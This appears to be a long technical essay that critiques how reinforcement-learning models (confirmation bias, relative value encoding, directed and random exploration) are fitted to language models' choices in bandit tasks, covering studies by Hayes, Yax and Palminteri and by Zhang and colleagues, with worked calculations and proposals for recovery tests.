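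Giving Claude the reversal task that the choice kernel failed despite its better fit would rule out a pure habit, but not the rival that matters here, which has a habit and also learns from rewards. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated a task in which the payout rates of two machines, 80% and 20%, swapped halfway through. Learners with a confirmation bias were slow to adapt, and so were learners with equal learning rates and a habit. Both kinds of learner also came to strongly prefer one of two machines that each paid out half the time.

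A choice between a safe and a risky machine works better. Suppose the safe machine always pays zero, and the risky one wins or loses a point with equal probability. A learner that takes wins more seriously than losses will overrate the risky machine, whereas a habit pushed simulated choices towards the safe one. Vidal-Perez and colleagues consider the test of little practical use for people, whose bias is too small to produce a clear preference for risk. Claude's estimated bias is not small. If a learner with rates of 0.87 and 0.10 kept playing the risky machine, its value would average

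(0.87 − 0.10) / (0.87 + 0.10) ≈ 0.79

even though the machine pays nothing on average. Such a learner should strongly prefer it to the safe machine. If Claude had shown no such preference, the fitted learning rates would have been in serious trouble.

A general liking for risk could produce the same choice, so Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task with four machines. Two have a high average payout and two have a low one, and within each pair one machine's payouts vary more than the other's. In the learning phase, the subject always chooses between a high-paying and a low-paying machine and sees both outcomes. Later it chooses, without feedback, between machines with the same average. A subject with a confirmation bias will have overweighted the good results of the high-paying machines, because it mostly chose them during learning, and should now prefer the more variable of the two. It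 will have overweighted the bad results of the low-paying machines, which it mostly passed over, and should prefer the less variable one. A subject that likes risk would choose the more variable machine in both pairs. A subject that tends to repeat its choices but learns equally from good and bad outcomes would have no preference, because it would have chosen the two machines in each pair about equally often.

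### A subject that makes no random choices

Simulated learners in a recovery test draw each choice at random from the softmax probabilities. But Claude at a sampling temperature of zero gives its most likely answer, so the same prompt should always produce the same choice. The 50 runs differed because the payouts, the letters and the order of the casinos varied.

This changes the meaning of the inverse temperature β. In a person, a low β can reflect lapses of attention or a wish to explore. When a subject makes no random choices, each departure from the fitted rule has a cause that the rule leaves out. For example, Claude might prefer one letter to another. Each machine has to keep its letter throughout a run for the list of past payouts to make sense, so this preference would favour the same machine on every visit. The resulting choices can show up in the fit as noise or, as a habit can,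 as a low learning rate from losses.

A temperature of zero also exaggerates small tendencies. If Claude gives a 55% probability to playing the same machine again after a loss, it would stay 55% of the time at a temperature of one and every time at zero. The two-rate candidate could match such behaviour only with a very low α⁻. The temperature setting may therefore be part of the reason Claude's bias looks stronger than people's.

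An ordinary recovery test would miss all of this because it simulates departures from the rule as independent random errors, which average out over many runs. Claude's departures would recur whenever the same circumstances did, so collecting more runs would increase confidence in the comparison without making it more accurate.

Researchers could instead run the language model at a temperature of one, where its answers are random draws. If the developer reveals the probability of each possible answer, they could fit those probabilities directly, which preserves the difference between a probability of 55% and one of 95%. To judge the published result, they would have to simulate learners that always choose the option with the highest combined score for value and habit, and vary only the payouts, letters and casino order. Some of these learners should have equal learning rates and either a habit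 or a favourite letter. Fitting the two original candidate models to their choices would show how often such learners are wrongly classified as optimists.

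## Do language models judge rewards by comparison?

A learner can form skewed preferences from a fair record of payouts if it learns more from wins than from losses. It can also do so if it judges each payout against the alternatives, so that $18 counts as a good result beside $15 and a poor one beside $24. People do this in gambling tasks. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) looked for the same bias in four language models of early 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. They compared eight candidate models of the language models' choices and noticed that a candidate without relative judgement could still produce part of the bias.

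### Breaking up the pairs

The researchers took five bandit tasks from experiments with people. Each task begins with a training phase, in which the slot machines are in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and the language model chooses from one group at a time. After every choice, the prompt gains a line with the payouts of all the machines in the group, including those the model did not choose. In the transfer test that follows, the model chooses between all pairs of machines, with no further payouts. Most of these pairs are new.

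Task 3 shows the idea most clearly. Its eight machines paid $15, $18, $21 and so on up to $36 on average, with a standard deviation of $1. Training paired $15 with $18, $21 with $24, $27 with $30, and $33 with $36, and each pair appeared 15 times. Six of the 28 pairs in the transfer test combined the better machine from one training pair with the worse machine from a higher-paying pair, such as $18 with $21. A player who wants money should take the $21 machine, but one who remembers only which machine was better in each training pair will take the $18 machine.

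A standard prompt listed only the payouts, and a comparisons prompt added how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. Each combination of task, language model and prompt was run 30 times at a sampling temperature of zero, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table shows how often the four language models, taken together, chose the machine with the better record in its own group. The ideal player always chooses the machine with the higher average payout, so a share above the ideal player's indicates a relative bias.

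| Task | Machines | Payouts | Ideal player | Standard prompt | Comparisons prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 in pairs | Wins and losses of up to €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 4 in pairs | 1 point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 8 in pairs | About $12 to $39 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 10 in pairs and threes | About $8 to $92 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 8 in pairs | $10 to $44 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

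The excess was statistically significant in tasks 3 and 5 with the standard prompt, and in every task except task 4 with the comparisons prompt. Spelling out the comparisons raised average accuracy in training from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show a similar trade-off, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that agreement between human and language model choices does not by itself identify a common mechanism.

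### Eight candidates and one weight

In the candidate models, each payout x first becomes a subjective value v:

v = (1 − ω) · x_abs + ω · x_rel

Here x_abs is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far in any group, on a scale from 0 to 1. x_rel is its position between the lowest and highest payouts of the current trial only. With two machines, x_rel is 1 for the higher payout and 0 for the lower, however small the difference. The weight ω sets how much the comparison counts, and at ω = 0 the learner responds only to absolute amounts.

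The value then enters the Rescorla–Wagner and softmax rules from the earlier cases. Hayes and colleagues built eight candidate models by combining three two-way choices: absolute encoding (ω fixed at zero) or relative encoding (ω free), one learning rate or two, and one inverse temperature or separate ones for training and transfer. Candidates with two learning rates used one for confirming outcomes and the other for disconfirming outcomes, as in the fits to Claude's full-feedback choices. The response rule also had a parameter for bias towards the machine the prompt named first, so the largest candidate had six free parameters.

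BIC selected relative candidates more often than absolute ones in every task except the second. It also tended to select candidates with two learning rates, two inverse temperatures or both. In the largest candidate, ω averaged 0.131 with the standard prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons prompt.

An average weight of 0.131 sounds minor, but a small weight is enough to reverse some choices. Take the $18 machine, which nearly always beat its partner, and the $21 machine, which nearly always lost. On a range of $12 to $39, their absolute values are 6/27 and 9/27, or 0.222 and 0.333. Adding the comparison gives

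value of the $18 machine = 0.222(1 − ω) + ω

value of the $21 machine = 0.333(1 − ω)

The two machines are valued equally when ω is 0.10. The $18 machine leads by 0.324 to 0.290 when ω is 0.131, and by 0.428 to 0.245 when ω is 0.264. At the comparisons prompt's average weight, it would also slightly outrank the $27 machine, which it overtakes when ω exceeds 0.25. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that three of the four language models strongly preferred the $18 machine to one that paid considerably more when given the comparisons prompt.

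A few months before the main study, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo the choice between $18 and $21. It chose the $21 machine in 17% of 30 runs, and in 3% when the record stated the comparisons explicitly. When prompted to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, it chose the $21 machine in 97% of runs.

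The 97% is hard to explain with the value equation. In the candidate model, the learner makes the comparison when a payout arrives and then keeps only the blended value, so no instruction could recover the dollar amounts. A language model rereads the whole record for every choice. ω therefore describes how the language model used the record under a particular wording of the prompt, and the word "encoding" suggests a stored memory that it doesn't have.

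### An absolute learner with the same bias

Hayes and colleagues also plotted the absolute candidate's predictions with two learning rates and two inverse temperatures. This candidate reproduced some of the relative bias, but less than the relative candidate did. They suggest that a learner with a higher learning rate for outcomes that confirm its choices tends to repeat those choices, which generally favours the machines that did best in their own groups.

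A calculation for task 1 shows how strong this mimicry can be. One machine paid 10 cents three times out of four, which made it the better of its pair with an average of 7.5 cents. Another paid €1 once in four times, an average of 25 cents, but its partner paid €1 three times out of four. Suppose a learner always plays the better machine in each pair and has the average learning rates that the researchers estimated with the standard prompt, 0.483 for confirming outcomes and 0.166 for disconfirming ones. If a machine pays its higher amount with probability p, the learner's estimate settles at a fraction

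p·α_up / (p·α_up + (1 − p)·α_down)

of that amount, where α_up applies to payouts above the estimate and α_down to payouts below it. For the machine it plays, good payouts confirm the choice, and the fraction is 0.90 instead of 0.75. For the machine it passes over, good payouts count against the choice, and the fraction is 0.10 instead of 0.25. The learner therefore values the two machines at 9.0 and 10.3 cents, so a true difference of 17.5 cents has shrunk to 1.3. It is close to indifferent between them without having compared any payout with its neighbour.

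Task 3 leaves much less room for this, because its payouts hardly vary. All estimates start at about $25.50, the middle of the range, so the early payouts of the $18 machine are lower than expected and the learner adjusts to them slowly. After 15 of them, about 7% of the starting error remains, or 50 cents. Random variation in the payouts adds to the distortion, but the estimate for the $21 machine stays higher. Without random variation, the order would reverse only if the learning rate for disconfirming outcomes fell below about 0.06. A learner that slow would get stuck for most of training whenever it began with the worse machine of a low-paying pair.

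The unequal learning rates raise another problem. In the forerunner study, the prompt listed the payouts of both machines but not which one the language model had picked. Hayes and colleagues used this to rule out habit as the source of the relative bias. But without that information, the model also couldn't treat a payout as confirming its choice, unless it guessed its earlier choices from the payouts. The main study followed the same procedure and apparently left the choices unmarked too. If so, the gap between 0.483 and 0.166 probably reflects something that none of the eight candidates includes, perhaps a learning rate that falls over time.

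### What the new pairs add

In most of the tasks, training choices provide little information about ω, because the machine with the higher average payout also wins most of its comparisons. In task 3 they provide almost none. The machines in every trained pair differ by $3, so their values end up 1/9 apart under absolute encoding and 1/9 + 8ω/9 apart under relative encoding. Since the softmax rule multiplies this difference by β, a relative learner with ω = 0.131 and β = 20 chooses within the trained pairs almost exactly like an absolute learner with β = 41. With only these choices, the absolute candidate would have the better BIC because it has one parameter fewer, even if relative encoding had produced the data.

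The new pairs break this equivalence because a moderate ω turns a preference for the $21 machine into a preference for the $18 one, while changing β can only strengthen or weaken the original preference. This holds even for candidates with a separate inverse temperature for the transfer test. However, each run provides little evidence, since only six of its 88 choices put the two kinds of value in direct conflict.

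Task 4 has no such conflicts, but the middle machine in one of its groups of three averages $50, the same as the better machine in one of its pairs. An absolute learner with equal rates would be indifferent between them, while a relative learner would favour the one from the pair. In task 5, some trained pairs already contain a conflict. In one pair, one machine always paid $26, and its partner paid $27 four times out of five and $12 otherwise, for an average of $24. The language models tended to prefer machines like the partner, which usually pays more but earns less on average, as people do.

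Psychologists had already used new combinations for the same purpose. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, fitted an absolute learner and a relative learner to people's choices and used each to make a prediction for the first transfer trial. This is a harder test than the one Hayes and colleagues ran, because Hayes and colleagues fitted training and transfer choices together, so each model's parameters could be adjusted to fit the choices that were supposed to test it.

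### Does the weight return to zero?

The 2024 preprint and its eight appendices contain no model recovery or parameter recovery test. Because of the mimicry, a specific test is needed. An analyst would take the absolute candidate with two learning rates and two inverse temperatures, and give it the values fitted to one language model in one task with one prompt. They would use it to simulate 30 runs with the original numbers of training and transfer choices, then fit all eight candidates to those runs as in the real analysis. They would record which candidate BIC selects and the largest candidate's estimate of ω. They would repeat this several hundred times, then do the same for the other 39 combinations of language model, task and prompt.

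If the method works, the ω estimated from simulated absolute learners should be close to zero. The average estimate will be slightly above zero, because a weight can't be negative and errors can only push it up. The researcher should therefore compare the estimate from the real data with the spread of estimates from these simulations, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues do for confirmation bias. If 95% of the simulated estimates were below 0.04, a real estimate of 0.13 would be hard to dismiss. If simulated estimates of 0.10 were common, most of the apparent relative encoding could be an artefact.

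Recovery may well be decent, because the absolute candidate is the relative one with ω fixed at zero, so with enough data the fit should estimate ω as zero for an absolute learner. But that may take a lot of data. The simulations that separated habit from confirmation bias in the previous case needed about 7,000 choices, and the fits here used roughly 2,200 to 3,200. Small weights may be a particular problem. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes simulated learners that give rewards a variable weight in their choices. When that weight was low, estimates of both the weight and the learning rate could be poor even if the fit assumed the right kind of learner.

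The opposite error also needs a test. A researcher could simulate relative learners with equal learning rates and count how often a candidate with unequal rates, or an absolute candidate, wins. An absolute candidate could plausibly win where ω is small, because in the simulations of Garrido-Pérez and colleagues the simpler variants often beat the full candidate on data that the full candidate had generated.

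One result is evidence against mimicry as the whole explanation. The average weight doubled when the prompt spelled out the comparisons, but the learning rates barely changed, from 0.483 and 0.166 to 0.505 and 0.182. If the weight were only an artefact of unequal learning rates, it should have been about the same with both prompts.

Hayes and colleagues also recorded the 3,072 final-layer units of a fifth language model, Google's Gemma 7B without chat fine-tuning, during the transfer choices of task 3. They tested whether each unit's activity followed the difference between the two machines in absolute value, relative value or both. With the standard prompt, 19% of the units followed absolute value and 3% followed relative value. With the comparisons prompt, 2% followed absolute value and 72% followed relative value. This evidence does not depend on fitting a candidate model to choices, but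 it can't show that the units represent value. The comparisons prompt contains the words "more" and "less" on every line, and units whose activity followed the running count of those words would produce similar results.

### Thirty runs, one set of parameters

For each combination of task, language model and prompt, the researchers pooled all 30 runs and fitted a single set of parameters, restarting the learned values at the beginning of each run. Pooling lets an extra parameter lower the BIC with a very small improvement in fit. In task 3, a run has 88 choices and the pool has 2,640. If each run were fitted separately, ω would have to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.24 per run to lower the BIC, or 67 over the 30 runs. In the pooled fit, it has to raise the log-likelihood by only 3.94 in total, which is an improvement of about 0.15% in the probability of each choice. Real relative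 encoding would easily produce an improvement that large, but so might any other steady tendency that ω happens to fit slightly better than the remaining parameters do.

As with Claude, the runs all come from the same model weights, which is a reason to pool them. But they differ in their payouts, the order of the trials and the letters that name the machines, and the language model may not respond to all of these in the same way. Suppose that, as a result, ω was 0 in half of the runs and 0.262 in the other half. With the average inverse temperature for transfer choices, 11.3, the language model would choose the $18 machine over the $21 one 22% of the time in the first group and 88% of the time in the second. A single ω fitted to all the runs would fall between the two values and predict a nearly even choice in every run.

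Variation between runs could also change which candidate wins. A favourite letter, which could already have distorted the fits to Claude, might label the $18 machine in one run and the $21 machine in the next. The pooled candidates have no parameter for a preference that differs from run to run. They can best approximate it with a mechanism that makes early choices perpetuate themselves, such as unequal learning rates. A recovery test would miss this if it simulated all 30 runs with identical parameters, so some of the simulated sets should contain learners that differ from run to run. In the simulations of *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, pooling even reversed the apparent relation between receiving a reward and staying with the same option.

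A hierarchical fit is a compromise between using one set of parameters for all runs and a separate set for each. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used one for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, with 200 runs per condition. Each run got its own learning rate and inverse temperature, which the fit drew towards a common average. Researchers could also fit the candidates to 20 of the 30 runs and score them on the other ten. Whole runs are independent, which removes the usual obstacle to cross-validation in learning tasks. But this method can also select the wrong model, since held-out fit did not always identify the generating model in the 2026 simulations.

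### The machine named first

The language models also tended to choose whichever machine the prompt named first. The parameter for this bias averaged 1.18, so a learner with that bias would choose the first-named of two equally valued machines 76% of the time. At the average inverse temperature for transfer choices, being named first was worth about as much as an extra $2.80 in task 3, which nearly cancels the $3 steps between machines. With ω = 0.131, a learner with these average values would choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine 83% of the time if the prompt named it first and 31% if the prompt named it second.

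Wilson and Collins give a reason to include such a parameter even if nobody is interested in it. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, they simulated Rescorla–Wagner learners with a bias towards the left-hand machine, playing ten pairs of machines for 50 trials each. They recovered the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly when they fitted these choices without a term for the bias, and much better when they included one.

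Hayes and colleagues included the position-bias term and also shuffled the order of the machines on every trial. Shuffling keeps a preference for the first position from becoming a preference for a particular machine. If they had shuffled the order but left out the term, the bias would mostly have looked like random choice and lowered the estimated inverse temperature.

Wang and colleagues had language models choose between Planet X and Planet Y. The instructions always named X first, and the Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to the choices had no term for position. In one condition, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. The language models nearly always chose X first, and in most runs they settled on one planet. The fitted inverse temperature averaged 4.998 or higher, against an upper limit of 5.

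The researchers first interpret this as genuinely rigid choice, then allow that the candidate model might be misspecified. The second interpretation is more plausible. Once a player has settled on a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time, a player with an inverse temperature of 5 stays there only about 78% of the time, if the other planet still has its starting value of zero. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 left a planet after 3% of losses. Learned values alone would produce that rate only if the inverse temperature were around 14.

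The four language models that Hayes and colleagues tested are now more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the transfer test on newer ones. Later studies have examined related questions. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, for example, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared how 20 language models make risky choices when the prompt states the odds and when the models have to learn the odds from past outcomes.

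## How language models explore uncertain options

In the previous case, the language models saw the payouts of every machine in a group, so they never had to play a machine just to learn about it. When only the chosen machine shows its payout, a player has to risk money to find out whether another pays better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how language models handle this trade-off in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025). They fitted the same choice rule to language models, people and textbook algorithms, which raises the question of what the rule's coefficients mean for a player that doesn't follow it.

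### Two tasks and three kinds of player

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring, and people seem to use both. In directed exploration, a player chooses an option because they know little about it. In random exploration, choices vary regardless of uncertainty, so the player sometimes tries a worse-looking option by chance.

The simpler task has two slot machines with fixed average payouts, and each game lasts ten rounds. The averages come from a normal distribution around zero, so losses are as common as wins. The human data came from 45 people who played 20 games each for a 2018 study by Samuel Gershman. The harder task has four machines and lasts 300 rounds. The machines' average payouts start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and then drift independently, with a pull towards 50. The human data for this task came from 31 men in the placebo condition of a drug experiment.

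Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with two prompts, one asking for only a number and the other inviting the model to think out loud. They also tested o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at two levels of built-in reasoning, high and either low or off, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons. Each of the 11 configurations played 300 two-machine games and 15 runs of the four-machine task.

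The other players were three standard algorithms. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) scores each machine by adding a bonus to its average payout so far, with larger bonuses for machines it has rarely played, and picks the machine with the highest score. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each machine's average payout, draws a value at random from each distribution, and picks the machine with the highest draw. Epsilon-greedy picks at random for a share ε of its choices and otherwise picks the machine with the best average payout so far.

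### One formula for both kinds of exploration

The fitted rule assumes that a player keeps an estimate Q of each machine's average payout and a standard deviation S for how unsure it is. A Kalman filter updates both. It works like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with a learning rate that is higher for machines the player knows less about. S shrinks when the player tries a machine and, in the four-machine task, grows again while the player leaves it alone. The choice probabilities are

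p(machine k) = exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ]) / Σᵢ exp(β[Qᵢ + φSᵢ + ρRᵢ])

Here R is 1 for the machine chosen in the previous round and 0 for the others, so ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice. The coefficient φ measures directed exploration, and is positive when the player favours uncertain machines and negative when it avoids them. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low inverse temperature β as random exploration.

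Suppose a player has just chosen machine A, which has Q = 60 and S = 3, and the only alternative is machine B, with Q = 55 and S = 10. With the average human coefficients from the four-machine task (β = 0.168, φ = 0.879, ρ = 5.45), the player would switch to B 33% of the time. If φ were zero, the player would switch only 15% of the time.

The table gives the estimates of φ for both tasks and the regret in the four-machine task. Regret is the total number of points lost by not always choosing the best machine. Arrows point from the setting with less reasoning to the one with more.

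| Player | φ, two machines | φ, four machines | Regret, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 → 0.11 | −7.98 → −10.46 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 → 1.67 | −6.06 → −2.76 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 → 2.55 | −4.42 → −3.46 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | 1.20 → 2.56 | −6.56 → −4.19 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 → 1.10 | −4.19 → −2.93 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
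| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 1.40 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning moves language models towards the human mix of directed and random exploration in the two-machine task. They also conclude that in the four-machine task, language models explore more randomly than people and fail at directed exploration, even with reasoning. Reasoning still reduced regret in all five comparisons in that task. In the two-machine task, it increased regret in three of the five comparisons, for example from 10.9 to 16.6 for DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because ten rounds leave little time to benefit from exploration.

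### When the coefficients have only one solution

A candidate model is identifiable if no two different sets of coefficients give the same choice probabilities on every trial. If two sets did, no amount of data could show which was right. Zhang and colleagues give a condition that guarantees identifiability.

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between machines. For each trial, one can therefore list how far every machine's Q, S and R are from those of a reference machine, and stack these rows into a table X, called the design matrix. It has one column each for Q, S and R. Multiplying X by the coefficients θ = (β, βφ, βρ) gives the log odds of each machine against the reference. If θ₁ and θ₂ predict the same probabilities throughout, then

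X(θ₁ − θ₂) = 0

When X has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, the only solution is θ₁ = θ₂. Otherwise, a change in one coefficient could exactly offset a change in another. Because payouts vary randomly, the columns are very unlikely to be exactly dependent in either task.

But the columns can be nearly dependent. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports a test that recovered all parameters of a two-armed bandit model reasonably well, yet the estimates of value-guided and random exploration correlated at −0.79. Full rank also identifies the product βφ, so a researcher has to divide by β to get φ. If β is close to zero, a small product can give a very large φ.

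The condition also treats Q and S as known, although they come from a Kalman filter with its own parameters. Speekenbrink (2019) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models* that a Kalman filter combined with this kind of choice rule is not fully identifiable. Multiplying all the filter's variances by four leaves the learning rates unchanged and doubles every S, so halving φ gives the same choices as before. Fixing one variance solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues fixed all of them at the values used to generate the payouts, which makes the coefficients identifiable but assumes that every player knows how fast the machines drift.

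### Recovering parameters from the right rule

Zhang and colleagues also ran a parameter recovery test. They simulated 100 players for 300 rounds of the four-machine task, drawing each player's coefficients from normal distributions that matched the human estimates. They then fitted the same rule to the simulated choices.

| Parameter | True value | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of β | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.134–0.208 |
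| Standard deviation of β | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.038–0.071 |
| Mean of φ | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.831–0.914 |
| Standard deviation of φ | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.741–0.987 |
| Mean of ρ | 5.450 | 5.412 | 4.893–5.951 |
| Standard deviation of ρ | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.214–0.352 |

All six true values lie inside their intervals, but the interval for the mean of φ looks too narrow. Even if every player's φ were known exactly, a mean estimated from 100 players with a standard deviation of 0.85 would have a 90% interval of about ±0.14. The reported interval is about ±0.04, so either the table contains an error or the simulation differed from its description.

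Even taken at face value, the result applies only to players who follow the fitted rule with human-like coefficients. The language models' estimates in the four-machine task are far outside that range, with β as low as 0.044 and φ as low as −10.5. The test also doesn't show whether the rule can be distinguished from its rivals, since no rival was fitted to the simulated choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes even a successful parameter recovery as a best case, because the real process is probably more complex than any candidate model.

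Zhang and colleagues report no model recovery test in the paper or its appendices. Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues had run one on the four-machine task, with human-like coefficients, in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems* (2022). They compared the full rule, a version without ρ, a version with only β, and two Rescorla–Wagner learners. They simulated 64 players from each model and chose the best model by cross-validation.

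Model comparison correctly identified the full rule for 51 of the 64 players simulated from it (80%), but also chose it for ten players simulated from the smaller Kalman rules. It correctly identified the version without ρ for only 30 of 64 players (47%). The simulated φ values for that version averaged 0.15, so many of its players barely responded to uncertainty and were hard to distinguish from players with only β. The Kalman rules were easy to distinguish from the Rescorla–Wagner learners. This is fairly good evidence for using the full rule on people, but none of the candidates was an algorithm such as UCB, and none of the simulated players had coefficients like those fitted to language models.

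### The closest wrong answer

A language model almost certainly doesn't use a Kalman filter with a softmax rule, so the fitted rule is misspecified. Fitting it still gives coefficients, which settle down as the data grow. The values they approach are called pseudo-true parameters:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ln p_true(choice) − ln p_θ(choice)]

The expectation E averages over the situations the player gets into and the choices it makes there. The minimised quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the player's real choice probabilities to those of the candidate model. It is zero only if the two agree. Since the first term doesn't depend on θ, minimising the divergence also maximises the average log-likelihood, which is why ordinary fitting leads to θ*.

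A pseudo-true parameter depends on the task as well as the player. Suppose an epsilon-greedy player with ε = 0.2 chooses between two machines whose estimated payouts differ by 5 points on half of the trials and by 50 on the other half. The player picks the better machine 90% of the time either way. A softmax rule with only β can't reproduce this, because its probability of picking the better machine grows with the gap. The best-fitting β is 0.053, which predicts 57% for the small gap and 93% for the large one. If the larger gap were 10 points instead of 50, the best-fitting β would be 0.287, and the same player would look far less random.

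Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the misspecification. They describe their fit as a projection of a player's choices onto interpretable parameters, and say that the coefficients do not imply that the player thinks like a person. That description of θ* is accurate, but a coefficient called directed exploration is useful only if it still tracks directed exploration when the rule is wrong.

### Fitting the rule to known algorithms

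To check this, the researchers fitted the rule to choices from the three algorithms, whose workings they knew. In the two-machine task, UCB had a φ of 1.40, which they call large and interpret as strong directed exploration. That is only slightly above the human value of 1.08 and well below DeepSeek-R1's 3.61, but it has the expected sign.

They then extended the two-machine task to 300 rounds and varied ε for the epsilon-greedy algorithm. These are some of the results:

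| ε | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.25 | 12.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.53 | 9.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.72 | 3.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 10.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.07 | 1.49 |

As the algorithm made more random choices, β fell steadily, which Zhang and colleagues rightly count in favour of their interpretation. They say much less about φ. Epsilon-greedy never takes uncertainty into account, so φ should stay near zero, but it ranges from −4.53 to 27.07. With ε = 0, the algorithm tries each machine once and then never explores deliberately, yet its φ is three times the human value. The 27.07 partly results from dividing by a very small β, since the product βφ is only about 0.3. But the product is about 2.3 for ε = 0, so scale is only part of the problem.

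The researchers also varied the size of UCB's bonus for rarely played machines. φ remained positive, but the clear trend was that β fell as the bonus grew. More directed exploration in the algorithm therefore appeared as more random exploration in the fit. This suggests that the coefficients do not separate the two kinds of exploration, although Zhang and colleagues present the trend as support for their method.

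The four-machine task is even harder to reconcile with the projection argument. There, UCB has a φ of −9.98, although it adds a bonus for uncertainty. This is probably because UCB and the Kalman filter measure uncertainty differently. UCB counts how often it has played a machine and assumes that the average rewards never change. Suppose it has played a machine 50 times by round 100 and then leaves it alone until round 150. Its bonus for the machine grows by about 4%, while the Kalman filter's S more than triples. The small increase in the bonus makes UCB little more likely to return to the machine, so under the fitted rule it appears to avoid uncertainty.

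A language model's negative φ could also come from a wrong belief about the task, even if the model tends to try machines it considers uncertain. GPT-4o-mini, when thinking out loud, had a β of 0.044 and a φ of −10.46, close to UCB's 0.057 and −9.98. The prompt included the phrase "uncertain rewards over time" but did not explain that the averages drift. Zhang and colleagues note that both the language models and UCB tended to settle on a machine early, with exploitation peaking around round 50, as if the payouts were fixed.

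Habits are another possible cause. When the researchers dropped ρ from the rule, the human φ in the four-machine task fell from 0.88 to 0.16, because a tendency to repeat choices can look like avoidance of uncertain machines. The full rule only allows for repetition of the previous choice. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared the same 31 men with small neural networks trained on similar tasks. Both showed habits that depended on choices before the previous one, and these habits were stronger in the networks. As with Claude's learning rates, a comparison of language models' exploration should therefore include a candidate rule that also allows for repetition of earlier choices.

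### What survives the projection reading

Reasoning clearly helped these language models in the four-machine task. It reduced their regret by 31% to 59% across the five comparisons, and this result does not depend on any choice rule. But regret alone can't show whether they did better by exploring uncertain machines, by following the drift more closely or in some other way.

Two players with identical choice probabilities in a task would have the same pseudo-true parameters θ*, so a difference in θ* within one task also implies a difference in behaviour. Reasoning therefore changed how the language models chose. In the two-machine task, there is some evidence that it made them more drawn to uncertain options. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probit rule there, with its own coefficient for relative uncertainty, which rose with reasoning in all five comparisons, as φ did. This agreement between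 the two rules strengthens the evidence, though both use the same Kalman filter.

A model and people can have similar coefficients but behave differently. In the two-machine task, Gemini 2.5 Flash with high reasoning had a β of 0.45 and a φ of 1.10, compared with 0.44 and 1.08 for people. Yet its regret was 15.7, compared with 11.3 for people, a difference far larger than the standard errors of about 0.4. The estimates may have missed whatever made people more successful.

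The claim that language models explored more randomly than people in the four-machine task depends on the choice of rule. Every language model had a lower β than people under the full rule, but nine of the 11 configurations had a higher β than people under the rule with only β. In the full rule, β is the weight on estimated payouts, and a player with a low β can still be very predictable if φ is strongly negative. DeepSeek-R1 has a lower β than people under this rule, but its coefficients mean it would choose machine A 94% of the time in the earlier example, compared with 67% for a player with the average human coefficients.

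It's also doubtful that a low β reflects randomness in these language models at all. Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature of the three models without built-in reasoning and found no systematic change in the coefficients. If β mainly measured random variation in the models' answers, it should have risen at the low temperature. Much of the apparent noise may instead be regular behaviour that the formula leaves out, as in Claude's runs at a temperature of zero.

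The conclusion that directed exploration fails in the four-machine task is the least secure, because the same fit gives UCB a strongly negative φ. Comparing φ across the two tasks is also difficult because losses are common in the two-machine task and rare in the four-machine one. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that language models explore substantially more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones, so the difference in the sign of the rewards could alone change how much a language model explores.

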